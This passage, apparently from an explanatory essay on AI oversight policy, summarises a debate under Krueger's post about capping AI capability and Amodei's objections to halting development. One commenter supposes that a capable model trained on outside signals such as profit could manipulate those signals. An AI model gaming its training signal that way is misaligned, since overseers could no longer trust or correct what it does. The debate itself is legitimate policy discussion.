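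One commenter on Krueger's post argued that the danger comes from a system's capability, so a model clever enough to run a company could be dangerous even if people only asked it to summarise documents, and it would be better to stop building such models. The commenter added that if developers build them anyway but refuse to learn how to supervise them on hard tasks, they will have to train them on signals from the outside world, such as profit, which a clever model can manipulate. Krueger answered that the two restrictions are compatible, since a society worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

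His proposal is the only one of these that doesn't depend on the oversight assumption. It requires developers and governments to agree on a limit, keep to it, and give up whatever the more ambitious systems could have done. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development for similar reasons. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, because the benefits of AI are great and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.
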